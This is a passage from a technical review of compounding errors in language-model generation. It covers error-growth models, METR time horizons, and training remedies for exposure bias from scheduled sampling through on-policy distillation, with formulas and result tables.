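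Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the count was never wrong. Then, around step 100 of a new set of runs, Serval changed the count in the model's latest reply to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by ten about 20 steps later. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, each of those later updates is correct because it adds one to the previous reply, even though it doesn't match the true count. The bit-copying task from the theory of imitation learning behaves in the same way. In Serval's experiment, when each later message also stated the last correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

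The ledger also shows how errors can become more frequent for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes. The error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Codes that recurred after 150 or 300 steps could appear only late in a run, when there were also more old codes to confuse with new ones. Among codes that recurred after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so recognising a code after the same short gap had not become harder.

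### Two formulas for error growth

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that accuracy falls with length because small inaccuracies add up before the model has made any visible mistake. In adding two long numbers, each step needs only two digits and a carry. Attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each earlier token counts, should ignore everything else, but in practice it gives irrelevant tokens a little weight. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the resulting error typically grows in proportion to the length $c$ of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the error passes a threshold. If the error can point in $q$ independent directions, with a normal distribution in each, then

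$$P(\text{correct})=\Pr\!\left(\chi^2_q<\frac{q}{r\,c^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2_q$ is the sum of the squares of $q$ independent standard normal variables and $r$ measures the noise. For $q=2$ this is just $1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r=0.0001$, it compares as follows with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length | Accumulating noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
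| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

As tasks get longer, accuracy stays near 100% at first, because choosing a definite token at each step removes errors below the threshold. Accuracy then drops quickly, but for very long tasks it declines as $c^{-q}$, where $c$ is the task length, and ends up above the exponential curve.

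Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks included reversing lists, multiplying numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The formula fitted most of the results well, and they report that assuming independent errors at a constant rate did not. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. They suspect the model used different methods for different lengths, and the formula fitted when they prompted it to use a single method.

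A good fit with two adjustable parameters supports the shape of the curve more strongly than it supports the mechanism. Assuming that the error grows with the square root of the length gives about an equally good fit, so these data can't show how the noise accumulates. If the mechanism is right, though, much of the decline on such tasks has little to do with exposure bias, because the noise would build up even after a perfect prefix.

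Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, write down the opposite case, in which earlier mistakes cause all of the growth. Let $\bar e$ be the error rate after a correct history and let $k$ be the amount that each earlier error adds to the risk of a new one. Then

$$e_t\approx\bar e+k\sum_{j<t}e_j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_t\approx\bar e\,(1+k)^{t-1}.$$

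With $\bar e=0.001$ and $k=0.01$, the error rate is 0.27% at step 100, 2% at step 300 and 14% at step 500. It passes 100% near step 700, so the approximation must fail before then. Liu and colleagues call the model qualitative and do not fit it to data. Their experiments retried whole answers and did not record failures at individual steps, so they could not test the model. The formula also assumes that every mistake stays equally harmful, so it cannot account for the self-recovery that He and colleagues observed in prose. Planted histories like those of Sinha and colleagues could provide an estimate of $k$.

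The usual remedy is to check each intermediate result and retry if it fails. Liu and colleagues prove that more retries make it more likely that some result passes the check, but don't make the results that pass any more accurate. If accepted errors are never repaired, a 100-step task succeeds 95% of the time only if at most about one in 2,000 accepted results is wrong.

### Task length in human time

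METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses more realistic tasks, mostly in software, and measures their length by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR estimates both from one curve fitted to the model's successes and failures.

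Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a model might have a half-life, meaning a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time. The chance of success at a task of length $t$ is then $2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon, and the two horizons have a fixed ratio:

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx0.32 .$$

If the risk increased during a task, as it would if trouble bred more trouble, the ratio would be higher. It would be 0.57 for a risk that grows in proportion to the time already spent, and it is 0.66 for the accumulating-noise curve in the table above. METR's figures are well below 0.32:

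| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (METR's original task suite) | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 6 min | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 |

If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, a 50% horizon of 4 h 49 min would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, over three times what METR measured for Opus 4.5. Taken at face value, this gap means that the risk falls as the task goes on, whereas compounding errors would make it rise.

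Uneven difficulty is a simpler explanation. Suppose half of all tasks suit a model well, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, and the other half suit it badly, with a half-life of 10 minutes. Its 80% horizon over the whole collection is then about 7 minutes and its 50% horizon about 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.15, even though the risk of failure is constant within every task. Whether the model completes a task depends largely on which kind it is, so it fails many short tasks and completes many long ones. Such a mixture could equally conceal a rising risk within each task.

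Human time is also a poor measure of how many steps a model takes. A person may spend an hour reading code that a model processes at once, or a minute on something that takes the model dozens of attempts. If the number of steps grew with the square root of human time, a constant risk per step would produce a ratio of $0.32^2\approx0.10$, very close to the figure for Opus 4.5.

The higher ratio for Mythos Preview may only reflect measurement uncertainty. METR's interval for the model's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and a value of 9.6 hours would give the ratio of 0.32 expected if the risk of failure were constant. METR also says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

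Measuring a task's length in steps avoids the problem with human time, but it doesn't separate length from difficulty. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that takes a simulated 3D world through a series of stages. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both running in the coding tool Claude Code, scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in another coding tool, Codex CLI, so the decline depends on the tools around a model as well as on the model. But a world with 13 connected stages is also harder to design than one with three, which alone could explain the lower scores.

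## Training experiments before 2024: showing models their own output

DAgger trains a model on prefixes the model has written itself, with an expert supplying the right continuation. Researchers working on captioning and translation had no such expert, and the methods they tried between 2015 and 2023 differ mainly in what they used instead. The results suggest that training a model on its own output helps little if the training target for a drifted prefix is wrong. All of these experiments used models much weaker than current ones.

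### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling keeps the next token from the data as the target and changes only the prefix. At every position in a training sentence, a biased coin decides whether the model's next input is the real token or one that the model has just predicted. Early in training those predictions are almost random, so Bengio and colleagues started with real tokens and used them less and less. In one of their three schedules, the probability of using the real token after $i$ updates is

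$$a_i=\frac{k}{k+e^{i/k}} .$$

With $k=1{,}000$, this probability is 95% after 4,000 updates, 50% after about 6,900 and 4% after 10,000. Of the other two schedules, one falls linearly and the other exponentially.

Their main test was image captioning, with a recurrent network trained on 75,000 photographs. Both scores measure overlap with captions that people wrote:

| Tokens in the training prefixes | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
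|---|---|---|
| Real tokens only | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Scheduled sampling with random words instead of the model's | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| The model's own tokens only | 11.2 | 49.7 |

An entry based on scheduled sampling won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. Training with random words in place of the model's own output gave about a fifth of the gain in BLEU and half of the gain in CIDEr, so part of the benefit did not come from showing the model its own mistakes. This fits Schmidt's suspicion that such remedies work partly as regularisation.

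In parsing, where the model writes a sentence's grammatical structure as a string of symbols, accuracy (F1) rose from 86.5 to 88.1. The training set had only 40,000 sentences, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the gain came from less overfitting or from a smaller mismatch between training and use.

The speech experiment gives much stronger evidence of exposure bias. The model had to label each short slice of a recording, which had about 300 slices, using the sound and the previous label. After ordinary training, it got 15% of labels wrong when given the true previous label, but 46% wrong when it had to use its own. The two figures come from different sets of recordings, but this explains little of the gap, since a model trained only on its own labels had error rates of 34.6% and 35.8% on the same two sets. Neighbouring slices usually share a label, so the ordinary model had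 learned to rely too much on the previous label and too little on the sound. The best version of scheduled sampling reduced the error rate to 34.5% when the model used its own previous labels.

### Huszár's proof

Scheduled sampling can give the model the wrong target, because it takes each target word from the training sentence even when the model has written a different prefix. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of the training sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk" so far, the next target is "walk" again.

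Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this is a flaw in the objective itself, which more data or a bigger network would not remove. Take sequences of two tokens. Let $p_1$ and $q_1$ be the distributions of the first token in the data and in the model, $p_2$ the overall distribution of the second token in the data, and $a$ the probability of keeping the real first token. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises

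$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|q_1)+a\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_1}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid z)\big)+(1-a)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_1}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_2\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid z)\big).$$

The first two terms are zero when the model matches the data, but the last is generally nonzero. It compares the model's prediction after its own token $z$ with $p_2$, which does not depend on $z$ because the target comes from a sentence that may have begun with a different token.

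Suppose the data consist of "hot tea" and "cold milk", equally often. A training step picks "hot tea", the coin replaces "hot" with the model's own first word, and half the time that word is "cold". The model then learns to write "tea" after "cold". The best it can do under this objective is to give the right second word a probability of $a+(1-a)/2$:

| Probability of keeping the real first word | "tea" after "hot" | Share of outputs that are "hot milk" or "cold tea" |
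|---|---|---|
| 1 (teacher forcing) | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

At zero, the model ignores its prefix and learns only which words are common in the second position. This makes it robust to its own mistakes, but it fails to learn the two phrases, which teacher forcing would have taught it perfectly.

Huszár guessed that a method with this flaw could win a competition because training had stopped well before reaching the objective's optimum, and that the improvement was a lucky result of early stopping, the schedule and the kind of network. The input probably matters too. In the speech task, Bengio and colleagues report that the model trained only on its own labels effectively ignored them, as the proof predicts, and it did well because the sound largely determines the label. A photograph determines the next word of a caption much less, and the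 same kind of training did very badly there.

The 2015 version of scheduled sampling also passed no gradient back through the sampled tokens, so a word that led to later errors received no penalty for them. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) cites a 2017 finding that scheduled sampling can't distinguish local errors from errors that cascade.

People kept using the method anyway. It added no noticeable training time to recurrent networks, but it prevents transformers from training in parallel. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) was meant to restore parallel training. Another variant, *Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation*, appeared as late as 2023.

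### Rewards for whole sentences

One way around the missing target is to do without targets for single tokens. Ranzato and colleagues let the model write a complete sentence and then scored it by its overlap with a reference, using BLEU or ROUGE-2 (the share of the reference's word pairs that the output contains). Their method builds on REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. If the sentence earns reward $r$, and $\bar r$ is the reward the model expected at that point, the gradient of the loss on the score of word $v$ after prefix $s$ is

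$$(r-\bar r)\,\big(q(v\mid s)-\mathbf{1}[v=w]\big),$$

where $w$ is the word the model chose. The second factor is the ordinary log-loss gradient with the model's own word as the target. A sentence that scores better than expected therefore makes all of its words more likely, and one that scores worse makes them less likely.

In the experiments that introduced MIXER, training with REINFORCE alone made no progress, because an untrained model choosing among about 10,000 words at each step almost never writes a sentence that earns a useful reward. MIXER instead starts from a model trained with the log loss. It first applies the reward only to the last two or three words of each sentence and uses teacher forcing for the rest. Later rounds extend the reward toward the beginning until it covers the whole sentence.

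| Task and measure | Log loss | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

MIXER scored highest on all three tasks. Scheduled sampling achieved most of MIXER's gain in translation but lowered scores on headline generation. On two of the tasks, MIXER with greedy decoding also beat the other methods with beam search.

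It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from reducing exposure bias, because MIXER also trained directly on the test score. Training the headline model on ROUGE lowered its BLEU score to 5.8, compared with 8.2 for ordinary training, while training on BLEU raised it to 9.3. If the improvement came mostly from better recovery from mistakes, we would expect both scores to rise whichever was used as the reward. Both rose only when the reward was BLEU, so the evidence is mixed. Wang and Sennrich's later experiment with minimum risk training has the same ambiguity.

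A single reward for the whole sentence also gives little information about which word caused a low score, whereas a teacher model can supply a target at every drifted prefix. Later researchers tried to make the signal less noisy. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a follow-up that trained a second network to predict the final score from each token, and *Figure Captioning with Reasoning and Sequence-Level Training* (2019) lists further work on better baselines. MIXER itself has fallen out of use, but rewards on whole outputs have become a normal part of training language models. The reward now usually comes from a model of human preferences or a check of the final answer, and depends little on word overlap.

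### Professor Forcing

*Professor Forcing* replaces the missing target with a second network, the discriminator. The generator, a recurrent network, runs sometimes on real text, as in teacher forcing, and sometimes on its own output. The discriminator classifies each whole sequence as one or the other, using the generator's internal states and predictions. The generator trains on the ordinary log loss plus a penalty whenever the discriminator correctly identifies a sequence as self-generated. If the penalty works, the generator behaves the same way on its own output as on real text, and nobody has to specify the right next token after a flawed prefix.

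Professor Forcing helped mainly with long sequences. In one experiment, the baseline model learned handwriting from samples of 50 pen movements, a few letters' worth, and then had to produce 1,000. Volunteers preferred Professor Forcing samples in 77% of 768 comparisons. In another, models learned to imitate monks chanting, one audio sample at a time for 4,000 steps. On a scale from 1 to 3, listeners rated the results 2.20 with Professor Forcing and 1.30 without. The network's internal states when it was fed real data and when it was fed its own output also became more similar, though not identical.

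Professor Forcing had a tiny effect on text. It lowered the loss of a character-level model trained on 500-character sequences from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, and it made no difference for a word-level model or for audio sequences under 100 steps. This agrees with the small drift that He and colleagues later measured over about a hundred tokens. Some of the gain on handwriting may come from training at the right length, because Professor Forcing ran the generator on 1,000-step sequences during training, while the baseline never went beyond 50 steps.

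Training on the letter-by-letter task took three times as long. *Professor Forcing* warns that the method would be very slow with networks that train in parallel, as transformers do, and this slowness probably did much to limit its use.

### Language GANs

Huszár had recommended adversarial training. He argued that a model used only to produce realistic samples should ideally minimise reverse KL instead of forward KL, even if its samples become somewhat less varied. The objective of a generative adversarial network (GAN) lies somewhere between the two. A GAN has a generator and a discriminator, as Professor Forcing does, but its discriminator compares finished samples with real data.

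Many teams built GANs for text in the following years and reported better samples than ordinary training gave. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that most of these comparisons had measured only the quality of the samples, not their diversity, so a model that always repeated one good sentence would have received a perfect score.

Any language model can trade variety for quality by sampling at a lower temperature, which concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens. A common test uses artificial data whose true distribution is known. It scores quality as the average negative log-probability of the samples under that distribution, so lower is better. SeqGAN, an early GAN, had scored 8.74, and the best adversarial method had scored 6.91. An ordinary model scored 9.40, but lowering its temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50 without further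 training. At a temperature near zero, it scored 4.58 by writing almost the same sequence every time.

Caccia and colleagues therefore ran each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. On news text, ordinary likelihood training beat every GAN at every level of diversity. It did so both on overlap scores and on a test of how well a new language model, trained on the generated text, predicts real text. The only method to tie with it was cooperative training, on the artificial data. The GANs lost even though the team's own version got 300 trials to find good settings and the ordinary model got only 50. The best GANs had long pretraining on the log loss and a very small learning rate, so adversarial training had changed them least.

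Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias is a smaller problem than the difficulties of training GANs on text. This is reasonable for adversarial training, but that is only one remedy, and it could do more harm than good even if exposure bias were moderate or large. The sample outputs are also single sentences, which leave little room for errors to accumulate.

*A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022) notes that other architectures had overtaken GANs in language generation. *InitialGAN*, from the same year, claimed to be the first language GAN to beat likelihood training without any pretraining, but acknowledged that generating every training sequence token by token made it too slow for large datasets.

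### SequenceMatch and the backspace

Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, returned to imitation learning, with a loss that counts text the data would never contain. Let $\rho_{\text{data}}$ and $\rho_{\text{model}}$ be how often each combination of prefix and next token occurs in real text and in the model's rollouts, with later positions counting slightly less. Their loss is based on the $\chi^2$-divergence between the data and an even mixture of data and rollouts, which works out as

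$$\sum\frac{(\rho_{\text{data}}-\rho_{\text{model}})^2}{2\,(\rho_{\text{data}}+\rho_{\text{model}})} .$$

If a prefix never occurs in the data, its term is $\rho_{\text{model}}/2$, so the penalty is proportional to how often the model generates that prefix. Forward KL has no term for such a prefix, and reverse KL would be infinite.

Minimising a divergence like this normally takes a discriminator. Cundy and Ermon avoid one by adapting a method from imitation learning that reads a reward out of the model's own scores. Write $\ell(w\mid s)$ for the raw score of token $w$ after prefix $s$, and $s'$ for the prefix with $w$ added. Leaving out a scaling constant, the implied reward is

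$$r(s,w)=\ell(w\mid s)-\gamma V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\ln\sum_{w}e^{\ell(w\mid s)},$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Training pushes this reward up on real text and down on rollouts. Because a token's score includes the value of the prefix it leads to, a token that tends to lead somewhere strange loses probability even if it looks harmless by itself. The rollouts don't have to come from the current model, so training can store and reuse old ones.

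Sometimes no good continuation exists after a bad token. SequenceMatch therefore expands the vocabulary with a backspace token that deletes the previous token. The training data include occasional examples of its use, in which a backspace follows a random token.

The experiments fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight language model. In an experiment with 5,000 arithmetic problems in unusual number bases, SequenceMatch was more accurate than ordinary training and than behaviour cloning on the same data with inserted mistakes. Its advantage was small when the training data had no inserted mistakes. The test set had only 200 questions, and each method had two training runs. Cundy and Ermon also inserted wrong digits at the start of four answers. The model deleted them every time, but only two of the four final answers printed in the paper are correct, although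 the caption gives the number as three.

On general web text, the measure was MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares a collection of generated texts with human ones:

| Training | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.85 | 6.99 |
| Log loss with backspace | 0.84 | 7.02 |
| Log loss with a penalty on repetition | 0.89 | 7.10 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 | 7.13 |

The backspace alone gave no improvement here, so the gain must depend on the new loss. Each MAUVE score has an uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.03, so SequenceMatch is probably better than ordinary training, but its lead over the simple repetition penalty could be due to chance.

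Current reasoning models usually correct themselves by writing that an earlier step was wrong, which leaves the mistake in the prefix, whereas a backspace removes it. Removing it could be an advantage on long tasks, given how much planted mistakes in the history hurt the models that Sinha and colleagues tested, but the backspace experiments were too short to show this.

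## Training experiments: on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains a language model, the student, on text it has written itself. The targets come from a second language model, the teacher, which can predict a continuation for any prefix the student writes. After such a prefix, scheduled sampling often sets the wrong next token as the target, and MIXER sets none. Several developers now use on-policy distillation to train reasoning models, and experiments from 2026 tested which parts of the method matter. Most of the students in these experiments had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of that year.

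### How the method works

Training repeats five steps:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, reads the response and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. At each position, the training program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, usually with reverse KL.
4. An update to the student's weights reduces the total, treating the response as fixed text.
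5. The updated student writes new responses.

After "I took a walk", a teacher would put most of its probability on a full stop or on words like "in" and "through", whereas scheduled sampling would train the model to write "walk" again. On-policy distillation amounts to DAgger with a language model as the expert.

For a worked example, take the prefix "She poured the concrete into" and suppose that only two next words are possible. The student gives "her" a probability of 0.6 and "the" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With $q$ for the student and $p$ for the teacher, the gradient of reverse KL on the score of word $v$ is

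$$q(v)\left[\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right].$$

The reverse KL is 0.75, so the gradient is $0.6\,(1.79-0.75)\approx0.62$ for "her" and $-0.62$ for "the". The update makes "her" less likely and "the" more likely. A version that needs less computation uses only the word the student sampled and treats $\ln p-\ln q$ as its reward, which is −1.79 for "her" and +0.81 for "the". This is the REINFORCE update that MIXER used, except that a 1,000-token response gets 1,000 rewards instead of one.

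Step 1 is the slow part, and the student has to repeat it throughout training. The method also needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and normally a teacher with the same vocabulary as the student.

### From MiniLLM to common practice

ImitKD (2020), an early form of on-policy distillation, chose at random whether the student or the teacher wrote each step of the text. In 2023, MiniLLM (Gu and colleagues) trained students on their own text with reverse KL, and GKD (Agarwal and colleagues) mixed student-written and teacher-written text. Liao, Dong and colleagues trace this history in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) and note that the method was developed mainly for single responses.

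In 2025, the Qwen team used on-policy distillation in training its Qwen3 models. That year, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab presented it as an alternative that gives denser feedback than reinforcement learning, where one reward for a whole response carries only a few bits of information regardless of its length. The method has since been used to train the open-weight models MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

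This adoption doesn't show why the method works, because on-policy distillation changes three things at once compared with ordinary fine-tuning on teacher-written answers: the prefixes, the direction of the KL and the amount of information in each target.

### Separating prefixes from KL direction

In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao and colleagues trained a student on every combination of prefix source and KL direction. The student was Qwen3-0.6B-Base and the teachers were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and compared full next-token distributions, so the targets were equally rich in all four cases. The runs used either 128 or 4,096 tokens per response. These are the results with the 4B teacher on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

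| Prefixes | KL | Accuracy, 128-token training | Accuracy, 4,096-token training | Average answer length, 4,096-token training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Forward | 37.7% | 42.1% | 6,257 |
| Teacher's | Reverse | 41.3% | 43.5% | 7,951 |
| Student's | Forward | 34.3% | 46.4% | 2,031 |
| Student's | Reverse | 42.7% | 47.4% | 8,189 |

Across both teachers and four mathematics benchmarks, training on the student's own prefixes made almost no difference in the 128-token runs but raised accuracy by 3.6 points in the 4,096-token runs. By contrast, the advantage of reverse KL was larger in the short runs (3.7 points) than in the long ones (1.2 points). The effect of prefix source appeared only in long responses, as one would expect if it came from compounding errors.

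Training with reverse KL on long responses made the student's next-token distributions extremely narrow, and its answers ran almost to the 8,192-token limit. Zhao and colleagues reduced this by starting with short responses and lengthening them only while the student's predictions stayed varied enough. With the 4B teacher, student prefixes and reverse KL, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 47.4% to 61.4%, and the average answer shrank to 1,049 tokens. The gain over all four benchmarks was smaller, at 3.6 points. On MATH500, the schedule made more difference to accuracy than any switch of prefix source or KL direction in the table.

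The best student was sometimes a worse starting point for further training than a weaker one. After long training with the 4B teacher, the student trained on its own prefixes with reverse KL scored about 45% on MATH500, then fell to about 36% during reinforcement learning. A student trained the same way but with forward KL rose from about 40% to 45%.

Training on student prefixes also takes more computation. In the short reverse-KL runs, training on stored teacher responses reached 38 to 40% on MATH500 with substantially less computation, because the responses and the teacher's probabilities could be reused. The advantage of student prefixes therefore holds for an equal number of training steps, but not necessarily for an equal amount of computation.

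### Where off-policy training does as well

Piskorz and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found no consistent advantage for on-policy training. They trained Llama-3.2-1B students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, with Llama-3.1-8B teachers they had first fine-tuned on each task. They ran each combination of prefix source, KL direction and learning rate three times, for 150 steps each time. The best average accuracy was 72% with student prefixes and 73% with teacher prefixes.

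The direction of the KL mattered much more. Students trained with forward KL scored 71 to 73% in every setting, while those trained with reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72%. On-policy training also did not protect the students' other abilities, although some earlier work had suggested it would. Scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and dropped by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, whichever model had written the prefixes.

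Piskorz and colleagues tested sensitivity to the prefixes more finely by generating them from blends of the student and teacher, including blends that exaggerated the differences between the two. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into a formula that equals a target number. With forward KL, accuracy stayed above 80% across the whole range of blends. Reverse KL did much better on student-like prefixes at the lower learning rate, partly because it is slow to teach tokens that the student rarely generates. The logarithm in its gradient can also produce a very large update when the student often generates a token to which the teacher assigns almost no probability.

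The two studies reached different conclusions about which KL direction gives better accuracy, perhaps because their set-ups differed. Piskorz and colleagues used learning rates 20 to 100 times higher, which would expose the instability of reverse KL. Their specially trained teachers may also have given high probability to more tokens that the student rarely generated, which favours forward KL.

The results on prefix source are easier to reconcile. In Piskorz and colleagues' main experiments, the teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues also found no difference at about that length. When Piskorz and colleagues moved to mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, student prefixes with reverse KL gave the best result at the lower learning rate. They call this only suggestive because they ran each setting once.

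On-policy training did have a clear advantage on problems harder than those in training. Students trained on three-number Countdown scored 10 to 15% higher on a four-number version if they had learned from student-like prefixes, with either KL direction. This advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. Some of the strongest final models had learned from teacher prefixes and started reinforcement learning with close to 0% accuracy on the harder task.

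### Teachers on unfamiliar prefixes

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher can continue the student's text well. But a strong model would rarely write half a page of muddled algebra, so such text may be as unfamiliar to the teacher as its own mistakes are to a student trained only on correct answers. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this problem reversed exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays*.

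The experiments used Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the student. The teachers gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. As the response grew longer, the teachers' predictions after student-written text also moved further from their predictions after teacher-written text.

Neither result shows that the guidance is bad. Tokens sampled from the student have, on average, a higher log-probability under the student than under any other model, because the average difference is the reverse KL, which can't be negative. Even a perfect teacher should make different predictions after two texts that diverge.

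*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a more direct test, in which the teacher finishes answers that the student began. The teacher often reached the correct answer when the student's opening was short, but its accuracy fell rapidly toward the student's as the opening grew longer. The student's mistakes evidently make it harder for the teacher to recover, although the teacher's next-token predictions could still be better than the student's.

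The method in *Backtracking When It Strays*, MOTAB, tries to avoid such prefixes. The teacher checks each step of the student's reasoning by the typical probability it gives to the step's tokens, $V$ (their geometric mean). The student may continue as long as

$$V\ge\gamma_0\,e^{-\alpha H},$$

where $H$ is the teacher's uncertainty about what should come next and $\gamma_0$ and $\alpha$ are settings. The threshold is lower where several continuations seem plausible. When a step fails, the program searches backward for the sharpest drop in $V$, since the real mistake may have come earlier, and the teacher continues from just before that point. The final training text contains the student's flawed attempt, a word such as "However", and then the teacher's correction, so the student also sees an example of recovery.

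With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, MOTAB students averaged 66.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on teacher answers and 59.4% for the best version of a method that replaces bad steps immediately. Removing backtracking lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult 30-problem competition, from 34.2% to 30.8%.

But MOTAB practically tied with on-policy distillation itself when a Qwen3-8B teacher trained a Qwen3-1.7B student. MOTAB scored 33.8% against 32.9% on the 2024 AIME and 31.7% against 30.4% on the 2025 AIME. With eight attempts at each of 30 problems, these gaps amount to two and three correct answers out of 240. On MATH500, on-policy distillation was ahead by one problem. If unreliable teaching did great damage, avoiding it should have helped more. Wang, Yan and colleagues' claim that MOTAB needs less time and memory is safer.

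### Replaying the teacher's history

The problem could be worse for agents, which work over many turns and use tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. A bad action changes what the tools return, so the student's histories can move far from anything the teacher would meet. Liao and colleagues describe a trade-off with a bound on the difference between the training objective and an ideal one:

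$$|\text{ideal}-\text{actual}|\le\sum_{t}\Big[2B\,\mathrm{TV}\big(d^{\,t}_{\text{student}},\rho_t\big)+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho_t}\,\epsilon_t(h)\Big].$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the distribution of histories used in training at turn $t$, TV is the total variation distance, $B$ is a limit on the loss, and $\epsilon_t(h)$ is the error in the loss from using the teacher's advice in place of ideal advice. Training on the student's own histories removes the TV term but may increase the teacher's error, and training on the teacher's histories does the reverse. The formula is only an upper bound, so it doesn't determine which effect matters more in practice.

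ReOPD replays recorded histories from the teacher. The student writes only the next turn, and the teacher scores each token of it. Training therefore needs no live tools, and each rollout is at least four times faster. Early turns appear more often in training, with turn $t$ weighted by $0.6^t$, because the student is less likely to have followed the teacher's path as far as a late turn.

The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks with a Python tool. The 4B student scored 45.0 before distillation and the 8B student 46.8.

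| Teacher and student | Teacher's score | Fine-tuning on teacher's runs | On-policy distillation | ReOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B | 55.5 | 46.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 45.0 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-30B to Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | – | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-30B to Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | – | 56.5 | 56.8 |

On search tasks the two on-policy methods tied, with averages of 40.6 for ordinary on-policy distillation and 40.5 for ReOPD with the 4B teacher.

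Liao and colleagues say that ReOPD helps most when teacher and student are far apart, because the teacher is then less reliable on the student's histories. The table doesn't support this if distance is measured by test scores. The 30B teacher was furthest ahead of its students, but ReOPD's gains over on-policy distillation were smallest with that teacher, at 1.4 and 0.3 points.

Another experiment kept Qwen3-8B as the teacher and changed the model that wrote the histories. The teacher's own histories worked best, and those of larger or stronger models made the student worse. Liao and colleagues take this as evidence that a teacher's feedback is reliable only on histories it would write itself. That may be right, but a stronger model's histories are probably also less like the student's, so both terms of the bound could have grown.

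### Early tokens teach more

The usual on-policy distillation loss weights every token in a response equally. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* tested whether the tokens are equally useful by training a Qwen3-0.6B student, with a 4B teacher, on only part of each response. Training on the first 30% of the tokens matched or beat training on the whole response, while training on the last 30% barely improved the student.

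The paper attributes this to worse supervision at later positions, but the nature of the task could also explain it. By the last third of a mathematics answer, the method and most intermediate results are fixed. Better final lines can't correct a wrong approach, and a student trained only on endings never learns to choose a better one. Even a teacher that gave perfect supervision at every position might therefore produce much the same result.

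The proposed remedy gives each token a weight of

$$1-\frac{\text{disagreement accumulated before this token}}{\text{disagreement accumulated over the response}},$$

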